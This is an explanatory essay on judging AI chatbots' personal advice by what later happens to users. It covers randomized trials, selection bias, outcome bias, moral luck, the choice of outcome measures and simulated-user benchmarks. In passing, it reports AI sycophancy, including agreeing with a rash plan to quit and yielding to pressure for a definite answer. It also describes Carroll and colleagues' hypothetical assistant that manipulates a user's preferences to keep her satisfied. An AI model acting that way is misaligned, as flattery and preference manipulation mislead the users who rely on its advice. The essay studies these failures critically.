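# Judging AI advice by the real-world outcomes of the people who follow it

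## What it means to judge advice by its results

People ask AI chatbots whether to take a job, what to do about a sore back, how to pay off a credit card and whether to stay with a partner. Outcome testing means judging the answers by what happens afterwards to the people who get them. Researchers measure an outcome, such as income, health, well-being or whether a relationship lasts, and compare it with how the same people would have fared without the advice. The comparison is the hard part because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Researchers in medicine and economics have worked on this problem for decades, and they mainly address it with randomized trials.

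People ask AI for plenty of advice. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and narrowed them to about 639,000 from separate users. In about 38,000 of these, or roughly 6%, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health made up 27% of these requests and careers 26%.

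### From advice to outcome

Suppose a man who is tired of his manager asks a chatbot whether to leave his job. The chatbot suggests that he stay until he has another offer, and that he start applying this month. Before this advice can change his life, it has to change what he believes, perhaps by convincing him that a gap between jobs would cost him more than he had thought. The new belief has to tip his decision, and he has to act on that decision by writing applications on weekday evenings. The applications then have to lead to a job he likes better or one that pays more. The advice therefore affects the outcome through a belief, a decision and an action, and the process can fail at any step.

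Advice can go wrong at the start, because the chatbot has only the user's side of the story. Anthropic counts it as sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, when a model replies that quitting tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call". A chatbot can also fail to communicate good advice. Researchers at the University of Oxford gave nearly 1,300 people written medical scenarios and asked them to identify the likely condition and decide what to do. AI models do very well on standard tests of medical knowledge, but the university reported that people who used them did no better than people relying on traditional methods. Newer models may be better at communicating their knowledge, but a knowledge test would not show whether they are.

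Sometimes the advice does change people's beliefs, but it is unclear whether they are better off. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) draws on a trial by Soh and colleagues in which students, and later a national online sample, spent four days on career reflection exercises. Some did the exercises with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and others used a plain journaling interface. The GPT-4o group ended the program less committed to their career plans, which could have helped or harmed them depending on how good those plans were.

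People often do not do what they have decided to do, and some of the best evidence for this comes from a study that did not involve AI. Levitt (2020), in *Heads or Tails*, describes a website where people who were stuck on a decision flipped a virtual coin and answered surveys two and six months later. The site collected 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 on the question "Should I quit my job". Participants estimated beforehand how likely they were to make the change. Among those who were 100% certain they would and whose coin came up in favor of the change, only about 80% had made it two months later. Among those who were equally certain but whose coin came up against it, fewer than half had. People who try to make a change may also fail. Among people who reported trying to break a bad habit, the friends and relatives Levitt surveyed thought the habit was really gone in only about 21%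 of cases at two months.

Researchers can measure results at any point along the chain. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) reports a trial of 517 people with an AI career coach built on Claude Sonnet. After two weeks, people who used the coach had made more progress on their goals than people with no support, by about a third of a standard deviation. Their overall progress was not significantly greater than that of people who had completed a written questionnaire on similar topics. Goal progress falls in the middle of the chain. The man with the bad manager could send off every application on his list and still be in the same job a year later. He could also move to a firm that closes within months, which would be bad luck and wouldn't prove the advice was bad.

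Measuring an early step, such as whether people believed the advice, is quick and can show that the advice had some effect, but only the final outcome shows whether they benefited. However, if a trial measures only the final outcome and finds no effect, the researchers will not know whether people disbelieved the advice, believed it but did not act on it, or followed it without benefit.

### What ratings, benchmarks and satisfaction observe

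Most other ways of evaluating advice stop well before the outcome. In expert rating, qualified people read the answers and grade them. For *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice*, researchers at the consumer organisation Which? put 40 questions on money, law, health and travel to each of six AI tools and assessed the replies. This method costs much less than a trial and can catch a dangerous answer before anybody acts on it, but the assessors see only the text, not how a worried person reads it or what that person does afterwards.

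A benchmark score measures how often a model's answers to a fixed set of questions match an answer key. "Should I leave my job?" has no answer key. Evaluators can make one from expert opinion, but the score then measures agreement with experts and is only as good as their knowledge of what works. In *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, Weisenthal (2025) imagines a medical community in which doctors prescribe statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs, based on cholesterol levels alone. A model trained to imitate those doctors would take no account of what happened to patients' hearts. Weisenthal is writing about training models, but the argument also applies to grading them. The problem is probably worse for career advice than for statins, because cardiologists at least have large trials to consult.

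User satisfaction ratings come from the person whose life the advice affects, but users click thumbs-up after reading the answer and before living with it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined Claude.ai conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower users in ways they would regret, and found that these got thumbs-up ratings at a higher rate than the baseline. The paper leaves two explanations open, that short-term ratings are a poor guide or that people have a robust wish to defer.

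Waiting a while before asking does not fully solve this. In Levitt's two-month survey, people's belief that they had made the correct decision correlated at only 0.18 with their happiness, so people can be quite sure they chose well and be no happier than the rest.

Chat logs record what people ask and what the model answers, but nothing after the conversation ends. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, whom the person would have asked otherwise, or what the person did next. It proposes interviewing people some time after they receive guidance.

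### The counterfactual

Suppose someone follows up six months later and finds that the man has a new job and is content with it. This does not show that the advice helped, because he may have been about to leave his old job anyway. Levitt's data contain signs of this. At two months, people whose coin toss came up for change were 24.9 percentage points more likely to have made the change than people whose toss came up against it. At six months the difference was 21.1 points. Part of the coin's effect was to speed up changes that people would have made anyway.

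Statisticians make the question precise by defining two potential outcomes for each person. Let Y be the man's well-being six months from now, on a scale from 0 to 10. Y(1) is its value if he gets the advice, and Y(0) is its value if he does not. The effect of the advice on him is Y(1) − Y(0). If he gets the advice, we can observe Y(1) but can never observe Y(0), the counterfactual. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

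Holland also stresses that an effect is always relative to some alternative, so an evaluator has to specify what "without the advice" means. The man might have asked his sister, used a search engine or asked nobody, and each alternative gives a different Y(0) and so a different effect.

In everyday life, people get around the problem by assuming that conditions stay the same. Holland's example is a light switch. People who flick it on and off conclude what it does by assuming that the room is otherwise the same from one moment to the next. A man who quits his job cannot return to the same circumstances and try staying instead. Nor can a colleague in the same office serve as a comparison, unless the two would have fared the same as each other under either choice, and there is no way to check that.

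What researchers can estimate is an average over many people. Writing E for the average over a whole population, the average effect is

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)].

The right-hand side of the equation makes outcome testing possible because it contains two separate averages, which can be estimated from different people. One group gets the advice and provides an estimate of E[Y(1)], while another goes without it and provides an estimate of E[Y(0)], so no one has to be observed both with and without the advice. This works only if each group is a fair sample of the whole population, and the most obvious way of forming the groups does not meet this condition.

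### Why people who follow advice are a misleading guide

The obvious way to judge advice by its results is to compare people who followed it with people who ignored it. In the invented example below, 200 people received the same advice about leaving a job. Half of them are ready for a change, with some savings and a job search under way. For simplicity, ignoring the advice has no effect, and following it raises each person's well-being by half a point.

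| | Ready for a change | Not ready |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 100 | 100 |
| Well-being without the advice, Y(0) | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Well-being with the advice, Y(1) | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Number who follow the advice | 80 | 20 |
| Number who ignore it | 20 | 80 |

The 100 followers are mostly ready people, and their average well-being is 7.1. The 100 who ignored the advice are mostly not ready, and they average 5.4. Anyone comparing the two averages would credit the advice with 1.7 points, more than three times its real effect of 0.5. The other 1.2 points are selection bias. They come from the difference in readiness between the groups and would be there even if the advice had no effect.

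Holland gives the general formula. When the effect is the same for everyone,

observed gap = average effect + {E[Y(0) | followed] − E[Y(0) | ignored]}.

The term in braces is how much the two groups' outcomes would have differed if neither group had followed the advice. In the table it is 6.6 − 5.4 = 1.2. Researchers cannot compute it from real data because they never observe the followers' Y(0).

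*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a UK AI Security Institute trial in which people who followed a chatbot's personal advice gained more in well-being than those who did not. But followers in a control group that had only chatted about hobbies gained just as much. People who were readier to change may have been more likely both to follow advice and to improve.

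Levitt's coin lets us check directly how far such comparisons can mislead. Across all decisions at two months, people who had made a change were 0.449 points happier than people who had not. Levitt then estimated the effect of changing by comparing everyone the coin told to change with everyone it told to stay, and scaling up the difference to account for those who disobeyed. That estimate was 0.041, too small to distinguish from zero. For important decisions at six months, such as leaving a job or a partner, the raw gap was 1.011, smaller than the coin-based estimate of 2.153. Some of that difference may arise because the coin could only sway people who were undecided, and a change may do more for them than for others. But selection can also make advice look worse than it is, because people also make drastic changes when their lives are going badly, which would lower the raw gap.

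Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured. In Levitt's study, the people who made a change were younger, less educated and less likely to be married, and they earned less. Readiness to change is harder to measure. Weisenthal points out that an analyst who has left out something important, such as patients' social and economic position, cannot discover the omission from the data alone.

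### What random assignment does

Researchers can instead draw 100 of the same 200 people at random to get the advice. The other 100 go without it and serve as the control group, which stands in for the counterfactual. We assume for now that everyone who gets the advice follows it, though many people ignore advice, which complicates matters. Readiness doesn't affect a random draw, so on average each group has 50 people who are ready and 50 who are not. The advice group then averages 6.5 and the control group 6.0, and the difference of 0.5 is the true effect.

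The draw is independent of everything that was already true of these people, including their savings, temperament, the state of their marriages and both of their potential outcomes, so the term in braces is zero on average. This holds even if the researchers never measured readiness or thought of it.

"On average" matters because any single draw can be uneven. With 200 people, about one draw in three would put at least 54 ready people in one group and at most 46 in the other. If the advice group had 54 and the other group had 46, the measured difference would be 0.66 instead of 0.5. These chance imbalances tend to be smaller in larger groups, and statisticians can calculate how big they are likely to be. There is no comparable calculation for the bias in comparing followers with non-followers, and recruiting more people doesn't reduce it.

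Even a perfect trial measures only an average effect. An average gain of half a point could mean that everyone gained half a point, or that half the people gained three points and the other half lost two. Researchers can look for such differences by estimating the effect separately for subgroups, such as younger and older people or those with and without savings. If the estimates differ by more than chance would explain, the effect is not the same for everyone. If the estimates are similar, the effect may be the same for everyone, but people within each subgroup could still be responding in opposite ways.

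The average effect is the right number for some decisions, such as Holland's example of a state education director choosing one reading program for every first grader. A company deciding whether to give a chatbot's career advice to millions of people is in much the same position. But the man with the bad manager is deciding only for himself. Holland warns that when effects vary a lot from person to person, the average may be "irrelevant, no matter how carefully we estimate it" to an individual who wants to know how the advice would affect him.

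## Telling a good decision from a lucky one

If the man with the bad manager follows good advice and his new firm closes within months, his decision may still have been a good one. Luck affects almost everything people ask advice about, so judging the advice by what happened next can seem unfair.

Decision analysts have long distinguished good decisions from good outcomes. The Stanford engineer Ronald Howard named their field in the 1960s, and *A Framework for Clinicians to Improve the Decision-Making Process* (Yung, Ardern and colleagues, 2022) applies his ideas to deciding when injured athletes should play again. It defines a good decision as one that is logical given the person's uncertainties, values and preferences, and a good outcome as one the person would have wished for. Its version of Howard's model has four parts: the alternatives, the information, the way of reasoning from information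 to a choice, and the person's preferences, including how much risk they will accept.

An evaluator could go through these four parts before the man handed in his notice, asking, for example, whether he had considered a transfer, whether he knew how long people in his line of work take to find a job, and whether the plan suited someone with his savings. The answers would be the same whether his next employer thrived or went bankrupt. *I would rather be vaguely right than precisely wrong* gives the reverse case of a bad decision with a good outcome, a drunk driver who gets home safely.

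### Outcome bias

Most people accept this distinction but have trouble sticking to it. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey reported five studies in which undergraduates read about medical decisions and gambles. The students knew everything the decision maker had known, plus the outcome. When the outcome was good, they rated the thinking as better and the decision maker as more competent, and they were more willing to let that person decide for them. Yet the students the researchers asked said that outcomes should not count.

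Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) reran one of the medical cases with 2,058 Americans in *Twin-2K-500*. A 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but some patients die from the operation. His physician went ahead with it. Participants rated that decision from −3 (very bad) to 3 (excellent). The average was 1.66 among people who read that the operation succeeded and 0.88 among people who read that the patient died, even though the stated risk of death was 8% in the successful case and only 2% in the fatal one. The gap was still there when the same people rated the case again about a month later.

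Doctors who judge other doctors show the same bias. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome*, sent case descriptions to 191 Dutch physicians and randomly varied the ending. In a case of abdominal pain, 88% rated the care as adequate after a good outcome, 84% when they learned no outcome, and only 44% after a bad one. Part of the reason may be hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was. Physicians who read the bad ending put its likelihood at 32%, while those who learned no outcome put it at 15%. The ending made no difference in a headache case where the care was excellent, so this bias may affect judgments of very good work less.

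Graders can be swayed by the outcome even when they comment almost entirely on the reasoning. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025) asked 62 supervisors to grade trainee doctors who had all failed to consider a second possible diagnosis. About 97% of the supervisors' written comments concerned the diagnostic process, yet they gave an average of 6.26 out of 10 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient came to harm. The pass mark was 6, so on average the same mistake passed or failed depending on luck. Anyone who asks experts to grade AI advice should therefore keep them from learning what happened to the user.

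### Blaming and crediting an adviser

These experiments treat any influence of the outcome as a mistake, but philosophers disagree about whether it is one when people assign blame or credit. *Moral luck in investment contexts* (Max and Uhl, 2023) summarizes two essays, one by Bernard Williams and one by Thomas Nagel, both called "Moral Luck". Williams's example is the painter Gauguin, who left his family to live as an artist in Tahiti. Williams argues that our moral judgment of that choice depends on whether Gauguin succeeds as an artist, which he could not know when he left.

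*Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* presents Nagel as holding that luck affects blame only when somebody has already done something wrong. A careful driver who kills a child is blameless, but a careless driver who kills a child deserves much more blame than an equally careless driver who hits nobody. On this view, the man could not blame an adviser who had asked about his savings and prospects just because his new firm closed. But if an adviser asked about neither and told him to quit, and he then lost his home, that adviser would deserve more blame than one who gave the same careless advice to somebody who prospered.

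In *Dissolving the Puzzle of Resultant Moral Luck*, Levy (2015) argues that both careless drivers deserve the same blame. He says people evolved to treat harm as a clue to what someone believed and intended, because they could not observe either directly. Harm is an unreliable clue, so better evidence should override it. For AI advice, the record of the conversation usually provides better evidence. An investigator can use it to check whether the chatbot asked about savings, without knowing what happened to the man. Once the investigator has read that record, I find it hard to see what the outcome would add to a judgment of how careful the chatbot was.

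But investigators usually know the outcome. In *Investigators are human too* (2025), Lea, Budworth and colleagues gave 212 people reports of hospital incidents that differed only in how much harm the patient suffered. Participants held staff more responsible and recommended punishment more often when the patient died than when the patient suffered little or no harm. Patient safety experts showed the same pattern, though less strongly.

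Levy uses blame in a narrow sense, to mean what a person deserves for a past act. A company that withdraws a chatbot because its users are faring badly is trying to prevent further harm, so it has to find out whether the bad results came from the advice or from chance, but it does not have to settle the dispute over moral luck.

### One case and many cases

Suppose good advice leads to success 60% of the time and poor advice 50%. Success might mean having a job the person prefers a year later. One person gets the good advice, another gets the poor advice, and their outcomes are independent. Multiplying the probabilities gives the chance of each combination of outcomes.

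| | Poor advice succeeds | Poor advice fails |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice succeeds | 30% | 30% |
| Good advice fails | 20% | 20% |

The poor advice does better 20% of the time, and the two people get the same result half the time. A single result is therefore weak evidence. If someone thinks an adviser is equally likely to be good or poor, hearing that one client succeeded should raise their probability that the adviser is good from 50% to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5), or about 55%.

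Luck matters less in larger groups, because independent strokes of good and bad luck tend to cancel out. If 100 people get each kind of advice, the group with the poor advice will have more successes only about 7% of the time. With 385 people in each group, this happens about 0.2% of the time.

Besides getting the order right, researchers normally want a gap so large that chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time, the conventional threshold. With 385 people per group, the measured gap has to be at least about 7 percentage points. The true difference is 10 points, but the measured difference varies from trial to trial and will be at least 7 points in about 80% of them. This percentage is called the trial's power, and a standard sample-size formula set to 80% power gives about 385 people per group for this example.

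Averaging outcomes over many people can show which advice gives them the better chance, even though any one person's outcome is a matter of luck. This doesn't assume that a person's result reflects the quality of their decision.

Bad advice is also harder to excuse as bad luck when many people have followed it. *Better to Be Lucky Than Good* describes fertility clinics where staff and patients often put failed treatments down to luck. One doctor told a patient that with a 10% chance she would have to roll the dice 10 times. Even if the 10% is right and each attempt is independent, there is a 35% chance that all 10 attempts fail. She cannot tell from her own history whether the clinic is bad or she was unlucky, but she might be able to tell from the results of several hundred similar patients.

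### Where averaging fails

A trial can easily miss a rare disaster. Suppose the advice with the 60% success rate also ruins one person in 1,000. In about two trials out of three, none of the 385 people who received it would be ruined, and the researchers would report only the benefit. If a million people then followed the advice, it would ruin about 1,000 of them. Researchers would need about 3,000 people in the advised group to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and they could not estimate the rate precisely from one case.

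Averaging also assumes that people's luck is mostly independent. If a chatbot steers thousands of users into the same industry, a slump in that industry will hurt mainly the advised group and distort the comparison with a control group, unlike a recession that hurts everyone equally. Adding more people will not correct for this. If the correlation between any two advised people's outcomes is only 0.05, even an unlimited number of them provide no more information about the success rate than 20 independent people would. The remaining uncertainty, a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, is larger than the difference the researchers are looking for. Investment advice has the same problem, because one market moves many portfolios at once. Researchers would have to repeat the test in other years or with other industries.

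Some choices are too unusual to average over. If a woman asks a chatbot whether to sell her former husband the company she founded, researchers will not find hundreds of others in her position. Researchers could pool her case with other big business decisions to learn whether the chatbot's advice tends to help, but they would learn very little about the answer she got.

Finally, people can reasonably accept different risks. Yung and colleagues describe a young football player six months after knee surgery who wants to return quickly to earn a contract extension but worries about another injury. Another player with the same knee and a secure contract might sensibly wait. An evaluator who counted only injuries would mark down an adviser for respecting the first player's wishes. Advice to insure a home can also be good even though it leaves people with slightly less money on average, because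 insurers have to charge more than they expect to pay out.

### Judging the reasoning instead

These failures are the best argument for grading the reasoning behind the advice. Graders can do this as soon as the chatbot answers, for unusual choices as well as common ones, and they can penalize an answer that ignores a one-in-1,000 disaster before it happens to anyone. Some decision analysts go further. Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa, quoted in Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig's *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, call it "an erroneous view" to judge decisions by their consequences.

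Researchers already grade AI systems this way. For *MoReBench* (2025), experts listed what good reasoning should include or avoid in each of 1,000 moral scenarios, and researchers scored models' reasoning against those lists. The researchers chose moral dilemmas because more than one conclusion can be defensible.

Whether to judge by outcomes also depends on scale. *Benchmarking Strategies for Measuring the Quality of Healthcare* argues that outcomes are most useful for judging health care broadly, and that process measures become relatively more useful for judging a single hospital or doctor. A chatbot with millions of users is probably closer to a health system than to a single doctor, which favors judging it by outcomes.

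The main objection to judging a decision by its reasoning is that somebody has to decide what good reasoning is, and they may be wrong. Arkes and colleagues give the example of a person who is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS, thinks there is a 1% chance that it does, and concludes that antiretroviral drugs are useless. These beliefs are consistent with each other. South Africa's government under Thabo Mbeki held a similar belief, and by one estimate the resulting lack of timely treatment led to about 330,000 deaths.

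Arkes and colleagues also question whether inconsistency does much harm. In theory, somebody who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will keep paying to swap one for another until they run out of money. They searched the literature and found 107 articles, but no demonstration of this happening to a real person. A grader who deducts points for inconsistency may therefore be penalizing something that does little harm. Dunwoody (2009), in *Theories of truth as assessment criteria in judgment and decision making*, reports the related claim that how competent people appear depends on whether researchers check their judgments against each other or against the world.

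An AI's written reasoning may also have little to do with its recommendation. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined 13 models and found that nearly all used the language of mature moral reasoning, but some gave justifications that did not match their choices. A grader could rate such a model highly because it writes well.

Forecasts let evaluators check reasoning and results together. If a chatbot gives the probability that a plan will work, evaluators can compute a Brier score, which *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) explains. They add up the squared gaps between the probability given to each possible outcome and what happened, counting 1 for an outcome that occurred and 0 for one that did not, so a lower score is better. A 75% forecast for an event that then occurs scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. If a plan really has a 60% chance, a chatbot that says 90% will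 score better than one that says 60% whenever the plan succeeds, but over many such cases it will average 0.66 and the other will average 0.48. This method checks only the forecasts for paths that people actually took, and a chatbot could forecast well and still recommend the wrong path.

Researchers can also test whether people who meet a general standard of good reasoning have better outcomes in life. Parker, Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff (2015), in *Negative decision outcomes are more common among people with lower decision-making competence*, analyzed data on 360 people from the Pittsburgh area who took a set of hypothetical decision tasks, some of which tested whether they would keep putting money into something that was failing. Participants also reported which of 41 bad outcomes they had experienced, from bankruptcy to blisters from sunburn. The better-scoring half had experienced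 24.8% of the bad outcomes that could have happened to them, compared with 32.3% for the other half.

This gives the standard some support, but not much. Poorer people tended to score lower and have more bad outcomes, and adjusting for age and socioeconomic status shrank the association between scores and outcomes by about two-fifths. One result went the other way. Among people who could have run up credit card debt, better scorers were more likely to have owed over $5,000. The data are all self-reported and cannot show that better reasoning caused the better outcomes.

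Such a check also depends on which outcomes the researchers use. Geisler and Allwood (2015), in *Competence and Quality in Real-Life Decision Making*, gave the same list of bad outcomes to 175 Swedish adults. People who had avoided more of them reported fewer daily hassles, with a correlation of about 0.3, but they were not significantly more satisfied with their lives. Reasoning that keeps people out of bankruptcy may not make them much more satisfied, so an evaluator has to decide whether the advice was supposed to prevent bad outcomes or increase satisfaction.

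## Deciding which outcomes count

Career advice that raises people's salaries may do little for their satisfaction with life, so a trial's result can depend on which outcome the researchers measure. Before the trial starts, they have to decide what counts as doing well, for whom, over what period and by whose standard. Companies that train chatbots make similar choices, often by default. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that training on users' preferences treats an answer as a success if the user likes it at the time. They want providers to offer at least one opt-in mode optimized for long-term well-being, and to evaluate it by surveying users days or weeks later.

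That still leaves open what to ask in the survey. Anderson and colleagues mention reduced regret, progress toward goals, better relationships and more accurate beliefs. The same advice could improve one of these and worsen another.

### What each measure captures

Researchers can often get income and survival from official records, and neither depends on a person's mood on the day of a survey. But these measures leave out much of what people ask chatbots about, and even measures like these can conflict. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) lists the results of 55 large American heart trials. In one diabetes trial, more people died in the treatment group, even though the treatment made no clear difference to the main outcome, which combined heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths.

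Well-being scales let people judge for themselves how they are doing. On the Satisfaction with Life Scale, for example, people rate how much they agree with five statements about their life as a whole. People get used to changes, though, so an early gain may fade. Questions about momentary feelings can also mislead. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a woman in labor, who may be in great pain and extremely happy.

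Progress toward a person's own goals is closer to what they wanted from the advice. Researchers have to record the goals before anyone gets advice, or a chatbot could score well by talking people into easier ones. The measure also fails when the goal is a mistake. If a man wants to put his pension into a restaurant, the best advice may be not to, but if he followed it, the measure would show no progress toward his goal.

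Regret is a possible measure for almost any decision, but people have to guess how their lives would have gone had they chosen differently, just as an evaluator would. A chatbot could also reduce regret simply by assuring people that they chose well.

Another outcome is users' ability to decide for themselves. A chatbot could give excellent advice on every question and leave its users unable to choose without it. Researchers can ask people how capable and free they feel, or give them a new decision without the chatbot and see how they handle it. But somebody who asks which phone plan is cheaper probably just wants the answer. Anderson and colleagues would let users choose between a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them and a coach that challenges them. An evaluator could reasonably expect the coach's users to make better decisions on their own, but not the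 concierge's.

Letting users choose is also their answer to the objection that a well-being mode would impose somebody else's values. They concede that default settings and labels could still steer people.

The results also depend on how long researchers follow people. Leaving a job usually costs money at first, so advice to leave could look bad in a three-month trial but good in a three-year one. Researchers who cannot wait sometimes use early measures in place of later ones, which has its own risks.

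### An outcome few users would list

People who use a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets would probably not name loneliness as something it might affect. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI use affects loneliness by paying people to give it up. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. About 84% used it mostly for productivity, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the conversation topics the researchers collected.

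The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to go without AI assistants for fourteen days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Participants answered surveys before and during the two weeks, and again two weeks afterwards.

Loneliness fell by about 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group, a gap that chance alone would produce about 3% of the time. At the follow-up, when people could use AI again, the difference was 0.16. The fourteen-day group also reported more in-person interactions and more social support. They did not spend significantly more time socializing overall, but the gap between the groups widened over time. Working time did not detectably change. When asked how their social lives had changed, 7.7% of the fourteen-day group mentioned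 turning to other people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI.

Neither emotional state nor broader well-being changed detectably, so a trial that measured only those would have found no effect. People's sense of competence and autonomy rose by about 0.18 standard deviations each, but only at the follow-up, so a trial that ended on day fourteen would have missed the increase.

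The evidence has weaknesses. About 86% of the fourteen-day group completed the survey at the end of the two weeks, compared with 74% of the one-day group, and the people who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed. Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness. The fourteen-day group could earn an $80 bonus for complying, while the one-day group could earn $5.71. But about 19% of those in the fourteen-day group who finished broke the rules at some point, which probably made the measured effect smaller. Because the trial took away AI altogether, it cannot show whether advice or some other use caused the effect.

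Fortune (2026) reported similar results from a larger, four-week experiment with 12,365 French adults, who thought well of their conversations with a chatbot but may have ended up lonelier.

Researchers can look for such outcomes in advance by interviewing users and reading studies of similar technologies. In this case, earlier trials had found that people who gave up social media could become more sociable offline.

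### Setting the weights

Suppose a trial compares two career advisers with no advice. After a year, adviser A has raised average income by $3,000 and life satisfaction by 0.1 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Adviser B has raised income by $1,000 and satisfaction by 0.4 points. To rank the advisers, we need to know how many dollars a year one point of satisfaction is worth. If that value is $v, A's total benefit is $(3,000 + 0.1v) and B's is $(1,000 + 0.4v).

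| Value of one point of satisfaction | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $3,500 | $3,000 |
| $10,000 | $4,000 | $5,000 |

A wins in the first row and B in the second. They tie when a point is worth about $6,700.

Researchers can avoid choosing a dollar value for a point of satisfaction by dividing each effect by the standard deviation of that outcome and weighting the results equally, but this method still implies one. If income in the sample has a standard deviation of $10,000 and satisfaction has one of 2 points, equal weighting values a point at $5,000, and A wins. If the standard deviation of income were $30,000, a point would be worth $15,000 and B would win, even though the advisers' effects and people's views about what matters were the same.

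If one adviser does better on both outcomes, the weights do not matter. Otherwise, researchers can report both effects and the weighting at which the advisers tie, and let readers apply their own values. A company that has to choose one adviser for everyone must also choose the weights. It could ask users how much income a point of satisfaction is worth to them, but somebody behind on the rent will answer differently from somebody with savings, and an average may suit neither. For the worst harms, such as suicide, I think the company should set a limit that no gain in income can justify exceeding.

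### When advice changes what people want

Asking people how much each outcome matters to them works only if their answers stay the same. Suppose the chatbot persuades the man with the bad manager to retrain as a nurse, which pays less. He used to care mostly about his salary, but two years later he cares about his patients and does not miss the money. The advice succeeded only if we judge it by what he values now.

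The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative when it teaches people what it is like, which they could not have known beforehand, and also changes their core preferences. Her main example is becoming a parent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes a related case from Derek Parfit. A young Russian socialist expects to inherit a fortune and fears that it will change him. He tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. His later self might be rich and content, which a satisfaction survey would record as a success.

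Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue in *As Judged by Themselves* that when a choice can change what people value, as having children can, asking whether they are better off by their own standards may give no single answer, because they might be happy either way. In a trial, people who had children after getting advice and people who stayed childless without it might both rate their lives 8 out of 10. The researchers would find no difference, although each group's choice had helped form the standards it used.

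Richard Pettigrew proposes combining the values of a person's past, present and future selves, much as a society might combine its citizens' preferences. Paul objects that this treats our future selves like other people and assumes we can compare how well off the different selves are. The first objection matters less to an evaluator, who has to judge from outside anyway. The second applies fully, because the evaluator has to decide whether the nurse's 8 means the same as the office worker's.

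Other philosophers think people can choose sensibly without knowing what an experience will be like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a box that everyone enjoys looking into but nobody can describe, and argue that it is rational to look. Trial results could provide similar evidence about a major life change if almost everyone who made the change was glad they had. Paul replies that people who rely on others' verdicts are not choosing by their own values.

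An AI adviser could also satisfy people more easily by changing what they want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant has learned in training that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits, so it soothes her, and she ends up eating badly and feeling satisfied. But if advice were judged only by people's original preferences, a therapy chatbot would reinforce unhealthy ways of thinking that a client might otherwise have come to question. Carroll and colleagues compared eight standards and found that each either encouraged undesirable influence or was so cautious that the AI would often do nothing.

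A trial can record what people want before and after they get advice, and score the results by both sets of preferences. If the two scores disagree, researchers have to look at how the preferences changed. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes permissible changes from manipulation. If a man changed his mind about a job after spending a week on a hospital ward, his new preferences deserve more weight than if he changed it because a chatbot hid the pay from him.

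### Partners and rivals

Surveying only users leaves out the people their actions affect. A chatbot could coach a woman to hide savings from her husband before a divorce, and she would end up richer at his expense. Good interview advice may win one applicant a job that another would have gotten. Anderson and colleagues want harm to others to act as a constraint on the model. They cite Cheng and colleagues, who found that sycophantic models made users less willing to act for others' benefit.

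Researchers can give partners the same surveys, but it would be wrong to simply subtract the partner's losses from the user's gains. Advice that helps somebody leave a violent partner may make that partner miserable, and this should not count against the advice. For the same reason, whether a relationship lasts is a poor measure of success on its own.

### Why simulated users have no outcomes

Some benchmarks now cover people's lives as well as models' abilities. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues tested ten models on 809 metrics in areas such as mental health, careers and relationships. A second AI model simulates the user in multi-turn conversations, and a third checks each transcript for a particular desirable or undesirable behavior by the tested model. Across 48,540 conversations, the tested models showed the desirable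 behaviors in 68.7% of tests and avoided the undesirable ones in 53.1%.

In one conversation, a model first offered a balanced way of thinking about a job offer, then gave in to pressure for a definite answer and told the user to turn it down. ImpactBench presents this as a failure. It may be one, but neither the job nor the applicant was real, so nobody can find out whether turning it down would have been a mistake. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* acknowledges that the scores are "not direct measures of downstream effects on users". For example, a model that passes a test of supporting people's agency may not make anyone more independent.

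ImpactBench scores are therefore closer to process measures and, like expert ratings, can be an inexpensive way to detect bad behavior. To test whether they also predict outcomes, researchers could randomly assign people to a high-scoring or a low-scoring model and compare how the two groups fare.

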